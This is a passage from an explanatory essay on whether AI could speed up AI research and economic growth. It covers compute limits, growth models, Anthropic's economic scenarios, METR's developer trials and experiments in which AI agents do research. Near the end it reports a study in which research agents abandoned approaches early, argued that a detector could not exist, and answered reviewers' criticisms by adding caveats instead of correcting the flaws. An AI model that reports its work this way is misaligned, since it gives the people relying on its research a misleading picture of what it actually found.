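These estimates could be wrong if computing power, rather than cleverness, limits AI research. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for the final training of its products. If a project takes ten weeks and the researchers spend six of them waiting for experiments, an AI that did everything else instantly would still need six weeks, so it would finish the project only about 1.7 times as fast.

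A cleverer researcher might need fewer experiments, so the six weeks may not be fixed. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute to try to estimate how far one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill write that experts disagree wildly about how much a large AI workforce would speed up progress, partly because some think software improvements depend heavily on compute.

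Forethought suggests several ways around the limit. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, or work on methods that need little computing power.

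Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this is a basic feature of AI, algorithmic progress will run out unless compute keeps growing. But the pattern may only reflect what researchers were looking for, because companies that expect to have more chips every year have little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed number.

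Training the most advanced models can also take months, and a new model cannot help with research until it is ready. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if this time falls rapidly towards zero. Without this, growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose a new generation arrives every three months, and capability doubles in the first, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third, and so on. The growth rate keeps increasing, but capability is finite on every date.

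Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut each run to a third of its length and still use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model. They think slow training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But Ord's result implies that the runs would have to keep getting shorter without limit, which is a demanding requirement.

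### Many agents at once

A developer with a fixed model can still run more copies of it. How much this helps depends on λ. If λ were 0.6, a million times as much research effort would speed up progress about 4,000-fold. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that models of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel work than experiments have found. He finds that extra agents can get through many problems sooner, but that they add much less when a problem is hard, and that the gains may stop. He acknowledges that there are few experiments and that the results may change.

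In a METR test described by Cunningham and colleagues, people and AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from one run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research in general, but they fit the idea that agents quickly use up the easy improvements and then gain little from further searching.

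*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, similarly predicts that repetition and friction across whole laboratories will increase as developers add agents and compute, so progress would look more linear than exponential.

OpenAI's recently reported solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move, is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic view. Many people credit the solution to a large group of agents. If they are right, agents working together can solve at least some very hard problems, but the result would not show that twice as many agents could have solved this one in much less time.

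### Data and real-world use

Some improvements that seem to come from better algorithms may actually come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks this is true of most algorithmic progress. Filtering a model's training text probably helps only once, but AI could keep producing new material for later training.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that generating training data is easiest in programming and mathematics, because an AI system can write many problems, attempt them, and keep only the solutions that pass a check. Developers also build virtual environments, similar to video games, in which a model can practise a task an enormous number of times and learn from its score, as AlphaZero did with chess. Simulated practice helps much less with tasks such as managing a team, where nobody can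 write down the rules or how to score the result. Future AI might need far fewer examples, but according to the article, this will probably require new methods.

For tasks like these, developers may have to learn from real customers, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. But the need for real-world data is a stronger argument against a broad acceleration than against a narrow one. A company can check in its own data centre whether new code trains a model faster, so the core loop can keep running without customers. Some parts of AI development involve the outside world. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. But it notes that predictions about which tasks will resist automation have failed before. Designing new algorithms seemed fairly safe until Google DeepMind's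 AlphaEvolve began doing it.

### How much research effort better AI adds

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a strength of 0.1–0.2. He uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to show the loop's strength, but their own figure of 9% per ECI point gives a much higher strength of about 0.6, so doubling it would be more than enough for the loop to sustain itself.

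If the return to research is 1 and the elasticity of capability is 6.5, a strength of 0.1–0.2 means that each ECI point adds about 1.5–3% to research effort. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would then multiply research effort by roughly 1.3 to 1.6. This range is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and the gain in research should be smaller because research also needs compute. Amodei's guess of a 15–20% speedup in early 2026 was lower still. Different beliefs about how much AI already helps researchers could therefore explain the entire gap between Naam's estimate and the economists'.

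Garicano and Imas base their doubts about an intelligence explosion on β. According to Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they show that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, even as progress sped up. They also estimate a model of the feedback loop, which suggests that β is probably positive. But computer chips show that φλ can still be greater than β.

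Patel thinks AI will soon do far more of AI research. He argues that this research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already unusually good at, where progress comes from persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, by his account, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel believes AI improves this quickly wherever it can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and he thinks AI research meets both conditions. Because AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and never has to stop, he expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work per week as a human.

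With λ = 0.6, 50 times as much work would speed up progress about tenfold, and less if experiments could not keep up. Checking results also takes more compute in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but researchers may need a large training run to find out whether a new design works in a large model. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with tasks that take little compute to check, such as making a trained model run faster, than with designing new kinds of model. Patel's comparison with mathematics is good evidence that AI will speed up some parts of AI research, but weaker evidence that it will take over all of it.

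The disagreement is mainly about φ. METR's researchers also consider the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. They cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration because they do not find the evidence for any of the brakes overwhelming. METR later found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, a finding that *Iron Makes Iron* discusses. This does not settle the value of φ, because Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing.

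Even if φ is low today, it could rise sharply as research approaches full automation, because each additional task that AI takes over has a larger effect than the one before. If AI did half of the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. How far φ rose would depend on how much of the remaining time went to waiting for experiments, because faster AI researchers would not shorten that wait by themselves.

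## Models of AI and economic growth

Faster AI research raises gross domestic product (GDP) only to the extent that the new capabilities are useful outside AI laboratories. Economists who model this effect get very different results. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who expects AI to add 0.71% to American productivity over ten years, with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, whose scenarios reach GDP growth of 18% a year. Most of the gap comes from their assumptions about AI and the work it leaves to people.

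### Counting tasks and savings

The simplest way to estimate AI's effect on productivity is to multiply the share of the economy it affects by the cost savings there. If AI cuts the cost of some work by a fifth, and that work accounts for 10% of all spending, productivity rises by about 2%. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. It is accurate for small changes in an economy with efficient markets, and it doesn't require knowing how industries are connected.

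Acemoglu applied the rule to AI in 2024. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* lists the studies behind his estimate. One found that AI could affect about 20% of job tasks in the United States. Another found that companies could profitably automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which is about 4.6% of all tasks. The average saving in labour costs was about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total gain in productivity is about 0.7% over the decade. Acemoglu put the gain in GDP higher, at 1.1–1.6%. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* reports that Acemoglu called the effect "nontrivial, but modest", while the bank Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 7% to world GDP over ten years.

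Some of these inputs are out of date. The 20% figure comes from a 2023 study, before AI systems could work alone for hours on a programming task. The 23% figure comes from research on computer vision, such as checking products with a camera, and is weak evidence about language models. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the paper behind Anthropic's scenarios, estimate that by mid-2026 people were already using AI in tasks making up 14% of American work. They assume that AI was involved in a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of the total. Acemoglu's estimate allowed for 4.6% after a decade. His figure for the saving has held up better, since it is almost the same as the lowest value that Korinek and colleagues use.

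### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when productivity changes are large. If AI made legal contracts almost free, people would want more of them, but not an unlimited number. They would spend most of the savings on other things, and contracts would become such a small part of the economy that making them even cheaper would barely increase total output.

How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly people switch towards something when it becomes cheaper relative to everything else. If the elasticity is below 1, the goods complement each other, and total spending on the cheaper good falls even though people buy more of it. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI multiplies output by A in a share s of the economy, while the rest produces as much as before. If total output starts at 1, it becomes

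1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

With s = 30%, doubling productivity in the affected part raises total output by 18%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 37%. Under Hulten's theorem, the tenfold increase would almost double total output. Even if that 30% of the economy became infinitely productive, total output would rise only 43%, because the other 70% would limit it. Spread over ten years, a 43% gain is about 3.6% a year.

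This calculation assumes everyone stays in their present job. But if AI can do 30% of the work on its own, the people who did that work can move to the other 70%, where labour is scarce. If labour is the only input and workers can move freely, output becomes 1/(1 − s)² times its current level instead of 1/(1 − s), so it roughly doubles when s is 30%. The table applies both formulas to larger shares, leaving out ordinary growth.

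| Share that becomes infinitely productive | Output if workers stay | Yearly growth over ten years | Output if workers move | Yearly growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 3.6% | 2× | 7.4% |
| 50% | 2× | 7.2% | 4× | 15% |
| 90% | 10× | 26% | 100× | 58% |
| 99% | 100× | 58% | 10,000× | 151% |

Raising the share of work AI does from 90% to 99% multiplies output by as much as raising it from zero to 90%. People who expect AI to do nearly everything can therefore forecast enormous growth using the same formula that predicts modest growth when AI does 30% of the work.

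The elasticity matters as much as the share. At 0.25 instead of 0.5, making 30% of the economy infinitely productive would add only 13% to output if workers stayed in their jobs. At 1 or above, the gain would have no limit. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, but note that published estimates fall both above and below 1.

Charles Jones, one of Korinek's co-authors, assumes an even lower elasticity in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The paper finds that machines' productivity at a given task has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. It concludes that automation helps mainly by moving more tasks to machines, which improve quickly. But the tasks that people still do are "weak links" that limit the gain. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists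 talk past each other*, output in the model is only about 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might not be detectable until after 2100.

Coey objects that the model contains little about AI, and that growth economists would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago. This is a fair criticism of the model's dates, because a model fitted to past automation will tend to project a similar pace. It is less damaging to the argument about weak links, which applies to any technology that leaves some essential work undone. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers may change.

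### When machines can do nearly everything

A country normally cannot grow quickly for long just by buying more machines. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from its second oven but very little from its fiftieth, because no baker is free to use it. If AI and robots could do the bakers' work, the owner could add them along with the ovens, and this limit would disappear.

Suppose a robot with an AI system costs $200,000 to build, produces goods worth $150,000 a year, and can do any job, including building more robots. The owners spend half of each robot's output, or $75,000 a year, on new robots, which is enough to expand the stock by 37.5% a year. If 10% of the robots wear out each year, the stock and its output grow by 27.5% a year. Growth would be faster if the robots also became cheaper or better.

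The numbers in this example are invented, but Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use similar reasoning in their paper on explosive growth. They estimated that output would grow by more than 30% a year if an AI system could do one person's work for less than $15,000 a year and the economy invested at least a fifth of its output. They based the $15,000 on the price of computing power and estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. Both inputs are uncertain, and a robot body would cost extra.

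The Foundation for American Innovation replies by citing evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. The United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. This is a bigger problem for forecasts that depend on faster invention than for those that depend on reinvestment, because a factory can build a second copy of a robot without a new idea. Shortages of land, energy or minerals could still stop this kind of growth.

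Epoch AI's model, GATE, combines AI development with the wider economy. Spending on chips and research produces more capable AI, which automates more tasks and raises output. Part of the extra output can then be invested in more chips. The share of tasks that AI automates therefore depends on investment, whereas Acemoglu took it from studies of AI as it was in 2023. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth surges more easily in GATE than they expected, and that the model justifies much larger investment in AI. GATE's default settings add roughly 30 percentage points to yearly growth, according to the essay *On Not Feeling the AGI*.

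The essay's main criticism of GATE is that it leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, as Epoch acknowledges. These obstacles cause many of the delays on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow diffusion. GATE can show how fast an economy might grow if it used AI wherever AI was worth its cost, but not how long real companies and governments would take to do so.

Explosive growth would be unprecedented. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that income per person in the world's leading economy has never had a trend growth rate above 3% a year, despite steam, electricity and computers. But growth was close to zero for most of history, so its rate has changed before. Those earlier technologies also could not replace people in nearly all tasks, which is the condition for explosive growth in these models.

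### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues study less complete automation. They divide American jobs into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others, such as construction. In their model, AI affects only the cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers. They choose values for what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps, then calculate the effects up to 2030.

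| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
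| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Hulten's theorem closely approximates the productivity figures. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of work and people use it for 40% of that, so it is used for 12% of all work. Labour earns 60% of income, and the gain per task is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to the 57% in the table. Multiplying 0.6, 0.12 and 0.45 gives about 3.2%, compared with 2.9% on the same scale when Korinek and colleagues solve the model exactly.

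In the extreme scenario, GDP rises more than twice as much as productivity because companies build far more data centres and other capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by about 26% for each percentage point added to the return on capital. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would suggest a smaller increase, but argue that compute can attract money from around the world and takes only a year or two to build. The State of AI reports that if the supply of capital in the model responds half as strongly, the extreme scenario's gain in GDP falls from 32.4% to 21.3%, and average wages end up 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher.

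In the extreme scenario, nearly 18% of workers in cognitive jobs are unemployed in 2030 even with plenty of investment, because a laid-off manager cannot quickly become an electrician. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and almost the entire increase in GDP goes to owners of capital.

Faster research contributes little. Even in the extreme scenario, the model's stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% higher than it would have been without AI. Self-improving AI could still be important, because Korinek and colleagues treat improvements in AI as an input. The assumed 123% therefore already includes any gains from self-improvement, which Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably need. They leave out feedback from new ideas to better AI, and they expect the true effect of research to be larger than their estimate.

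The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. By then, AI does about half of all cognitive work in the extreme scenario. Growth of 15% could continue for a while as AI took over more of the rest. But physical work would increasingly hold the economy back, which makes a decade of double-digit growth much harder to explain than a single year.

### The argument for 4–5% growth

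In their September 2026 essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in advanced economies over the next 10–15 years, even though they accept that AI capabilities are exploding and expect this to continue. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline but do not present it as a forecast. That is close to the growth in Anthropic's substantial scenario and would be extraordinary for the United States, where annual growth peaked at 4.7% during the 1990s internet boom.

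They suggest thinking first about how rich a country will be, then working out the growth rate that requires. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, the economy would have to grow by about 6% a year for the next ten to double in 15 years.

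This arithmetic shows how large a forecast is, but a result that sounds absurd may still be correct. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) compares the extreme scenario with the pace at which China went from a poor farming country to a high-technology economy in about 25 years. But China could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed.

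Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory, and they derive it themselves from a textbook growth model by letting capital replace labour. But they object that such models rely on five conditions, all of which would have to hold in reality.

Automation would have to be fast and spread across the whole economy, including physical work. The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of how much physical work matters. With an elasticity of 0.5 and Korinek and colleagues' figures for labour, output would rise by about 60% if AI made all cognitive work free and other workers carried on as before. It would roughly double if all the displaced workers found other jobs. Spread over 15 years and added to ordinary growth of 2%, these gains would bring growth to 5–7% a year. Extra investment would raise the figure, but Moll and Imas's baseline looks reasonable if robots remain far behind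 AI software.

People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Moll and Imas expect some of the money to go instead to messy jobs that AI cannot fully take over, scarce physical inputs, and "relational" goods. Imas explained to Patel that customers who buy relational goods are partly buying a person's involvement. For example, many people would rather hear a human pianist at a concert than a perfect robot.

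Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows that even a mild preference for relational goods could keep labour's share of income high, because machines can become very numerous while the number of people stays limited. He doubts this will happen, because many goods unrelated to human performers will also stay scarce, and because people could spend the time a concert takes on much better machine-made entertainment. His argument is about who receives the income, but it also weakens the case that relational goods would stop growth.

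Someone would have to buy the extra output, and companies would have to invest in producing it. Uncertainty about demand can delay that investment, as Amodei's fear of buying computing capacity a year too early illustrates. The Bennett School criticises most economic studies of AI for examining how much more we could produce without considering what people would want it for. Korinek and colleagues' model cannot show unemployment reducing demand and so causing further job losses. However, people with higher incomes have so far kept finding new things to buy, so weak demand seems more likely to delay growth than to cap it permanently.

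Moll and Imas also list AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value. Such attacks would have to reduce output by more than 4% in one year to bring growth down from 15% to 10%.

Their last condition is explosive technological growth from automated research. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth passes 15% although people still do the physical work and research outside AI hardly speeds up, which suggests that a brief surge may not require both this condition and economy-wide automation. But the scenario requires AI to improve very quickly and companies to adopt it almost as quickly. Moll and Imas's case is also much stronger against a decade of such growth than against a single year.

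Moll has bet $40,000 on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side loses if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The increase is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession would not count. Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 in total against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. At these odds, MacAskill's side would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%. Moll could win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth, since several years at 12% would not reach the threshold.

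### What GDP leaves out

GDP could also miss some of the benefits of AI. If a woman pays an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return, the $300 counts towards GDP. If a chatbot she already subscribes to prepares it at no extra charge, GDP falls by $300 until she spends the money on something else. Even then, GDP may not record that she now gets both the tax return and something else for the same $300.

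GDP mostly excludes work that people do for themselves. A parent who uses AI to help a child with algebra, or to work out why the boiler has stopped, gains something that no company sells. Korinek and colleagues leave such uses out of their model, and Moll and Imas mention measurement problems as a further reason why GDP may understate the benefits. Slow GDP growth would therefore not prove that AI had done little for people, but it would still contradict a prediction of 15% growth, because that prediction is about GDP itself.

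## Experiments on how much AI speeds up work

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI helps people with real work, and the most direct way to measure that is a randomised trial. Researchers take a list of tasks, randomly choose which ones workers may do with AI, and compare the results. In a large enough trial, random assignment keeps differences in task difficulty or worker skill from being mistaken for an effect of AI.

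Early trials found large gains in programming. In one, developers who used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, built a simple web server 56% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) argues that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles many examples in the AI's training data. The paper reports a trial at METR that used real work instead.

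### METR's trials of experienced developers

In METR's experiment, sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. For each task, METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When allowed to, most chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet with Cursor, a code editor that has built-in AI. The developers logged their own hours and typically recorded their screens.

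The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

These developers knew their projects very well, fewer than half of them had used Cursor before, and the projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that many of the likely causes of the slowdown were specific to this setting and that later models might speed up the same developers. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools predate AI agents that can work alone for hours. But the developers' misjudgement of their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence about newer tools consists of workers' own estimates.

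In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The trial covered more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the ten returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so the trial alone does not establish that AI saved time.

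METR believes the true time savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would require them to work without it on half their tasks. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

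Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. With AI, all ten jobs take 78 hours instead of 100, a saving of 22%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%.

This argument assumes that developers can tell where AI helps most. The first trial gives reason to doubt that they can, though few people would confuse two hours with 20. METR found other problems that make the result hard to interpret. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a job had taken. One developer finished none of the jobs for which METR had prohibited AI.

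METR has considered several other designs, but each has a weakness. It could assign whole developers, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI, but the keenest AI users might then refuse to take part. It could also give everyone the same task, but *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that studies with assigned tasks do not show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs. Trials may also become more expensive as AI improves, because somebody has to pay for the hours of work without it.

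### Other trials and workers' own estimates

Researchers have also measured AI's effect in other occupations. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), AI raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14–15% on average and of novices by 34%. It saved a lot of time in professional writing, especially for less skilled writers. Consultants using AI did better on some tasks and worse on others. These studies tested chatbots or text-completion tools rather than agents that carry out whole projects, so they provide little evidence of how much the systems of 2026 would help in the same jobs.

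Recent trials may test older AI models. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two tools based on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Everyone built a web game similar to noughts and crosses, answered questions about their code, and then added new features without the agent.

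The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less. They did slightly better when adding the features, apparently because they started with a better program. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that advantage, the agent users did worse. A trial that ended when the game was finished would have measured the time saved but not the poorer understanding, which could slow later work.

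Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover newer tools. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent said AI let them work three times as fast but produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In an example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, but they may not have been worth four years of an engineer's time.

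Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR (2026) also gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff in the company's February 2026 risk report, citing its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

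In the 2025 trial, participants overestimated how much AI sped them up by about 40 percentage points. We can't correct the new surveys by subtracting that gap, because it comes from 16 people who used older tools, and many of them were new to Cursor. METR knows of no other study that has compared workers' estimates with the results of a field experiment on the same people.

### AI doing research by itself

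Other experiments have AI do a research task without human help. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system, while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites the code and times it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

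The models all faced the same problem, so the test shows a large improvement between them. This does not mean that Anthropic can train its products 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and a company has usually removed the worst waste from its own code already. Anthropic also does not report how far a person would get in several weeks, so the comparison with people covers only the first few hours of work.

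Tom Cunningham, one of the economists who modelled the feedback loop, has a theory of why such gains might not continue. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach the whole tree. In their formula, the share of apples left on the tree is

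λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, unrelated to the λ in the earlier model of research. h is human effort multiplied by how fast the human finds apples, and a is the same product for the robot. The second term does not shrink, however large a becomes.

For example, suppose a program has 100 possible improvements and an agent can find 60 of them. For each $1,000 spent, the agent finds half of the improvements it can still find, while an engineer finds a tenth of all that remain. If they work separately on copies of the original program, the agent finds 30 improvements with the first $1,000 and the engineer finds ten. With the sixth $1,000, the agent finds less than one. After $9,000 each, the engineer has found 61 and the agent just under 60.

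This matches METR's NanoGPT test, where the agents improved the training code cheaply at first and then nearly stopped improving it. Cunningham and Shetty also looked at a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%. Two AI contributions cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%, one by using faster library functions and the other by combining two operations. But larger gains do not always require deeper ideas. In another benchmark, an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard library.

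In the apple-picking model, a new generation of AI causes a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human pace. A more capable AI can reach higher branches and cause another jump. If new generations arrived every few months, the jumps could blend into fast, steady progress. The process would be self-sustaining if each generation, without human help, found enough improvements to make the next jump larger. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements are just out of reach, which nobody knows. The model also leaves out that AI can make human researchers faster and that human discoveries can create new easy improvements for agents to find, both of which could make AI's effect larger.

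Agents have also done well on a broader problem. Anthropic asked a group of them to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring system. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

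Many research questions have no score that an agent can try to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differs from the data a model is used to. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

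They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, although it had about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the detector could not exist. AI reviewers kept pointing out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

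Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions, and the median prediction was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's software for running agents. This setup made most of the same mistakes, so the failures were not specific to one model or its tools.

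Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders, including Narayanan and Kapoor, had already argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon. They disclose this as a possible bias and have published the reviews. The agents had six days, while the human researchers had spent months on their papers. The agents left much of their budget unused, so more time might not have helped much, but a stronger model might have. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest models because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research and the team did not yet have access to an unrestricted version.

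Blind review would avoid some of these problems. A system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and human reviewers are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference tested its process with two committees, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

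Anthropic has tested research judgement more narrowly. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, acted as judge. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

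Whether an AI's weak judgement would hold back a laboratory depends on how its researchers spend their time. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, an AI that can run and improve experiments could speed up much of the work even if it couldn't write a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept that faster AI development may not require open-ended research.

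### From faster coding to faster research

Even a perfect measurement of one task would not show how much faster a whole project goes. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to bridge this gap using Anthropic's records. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the other half. In the simplest model, research output is then proportional to

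(code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code and the same amount of other work gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research.

If the extra code is as useful as the old code, the eightfold increase in code rules out a stricter bottleneck, in which every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Under that bottleneck, coding eight times as fast would give a much smaller speedup in research, only 1.8 times, and researchers would have no reason to write eight times as much code. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their other work, so they would need only twice as much code.

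Kwa tried different elasticities of substitution between coding and other work, and found that the answer hardly changed:

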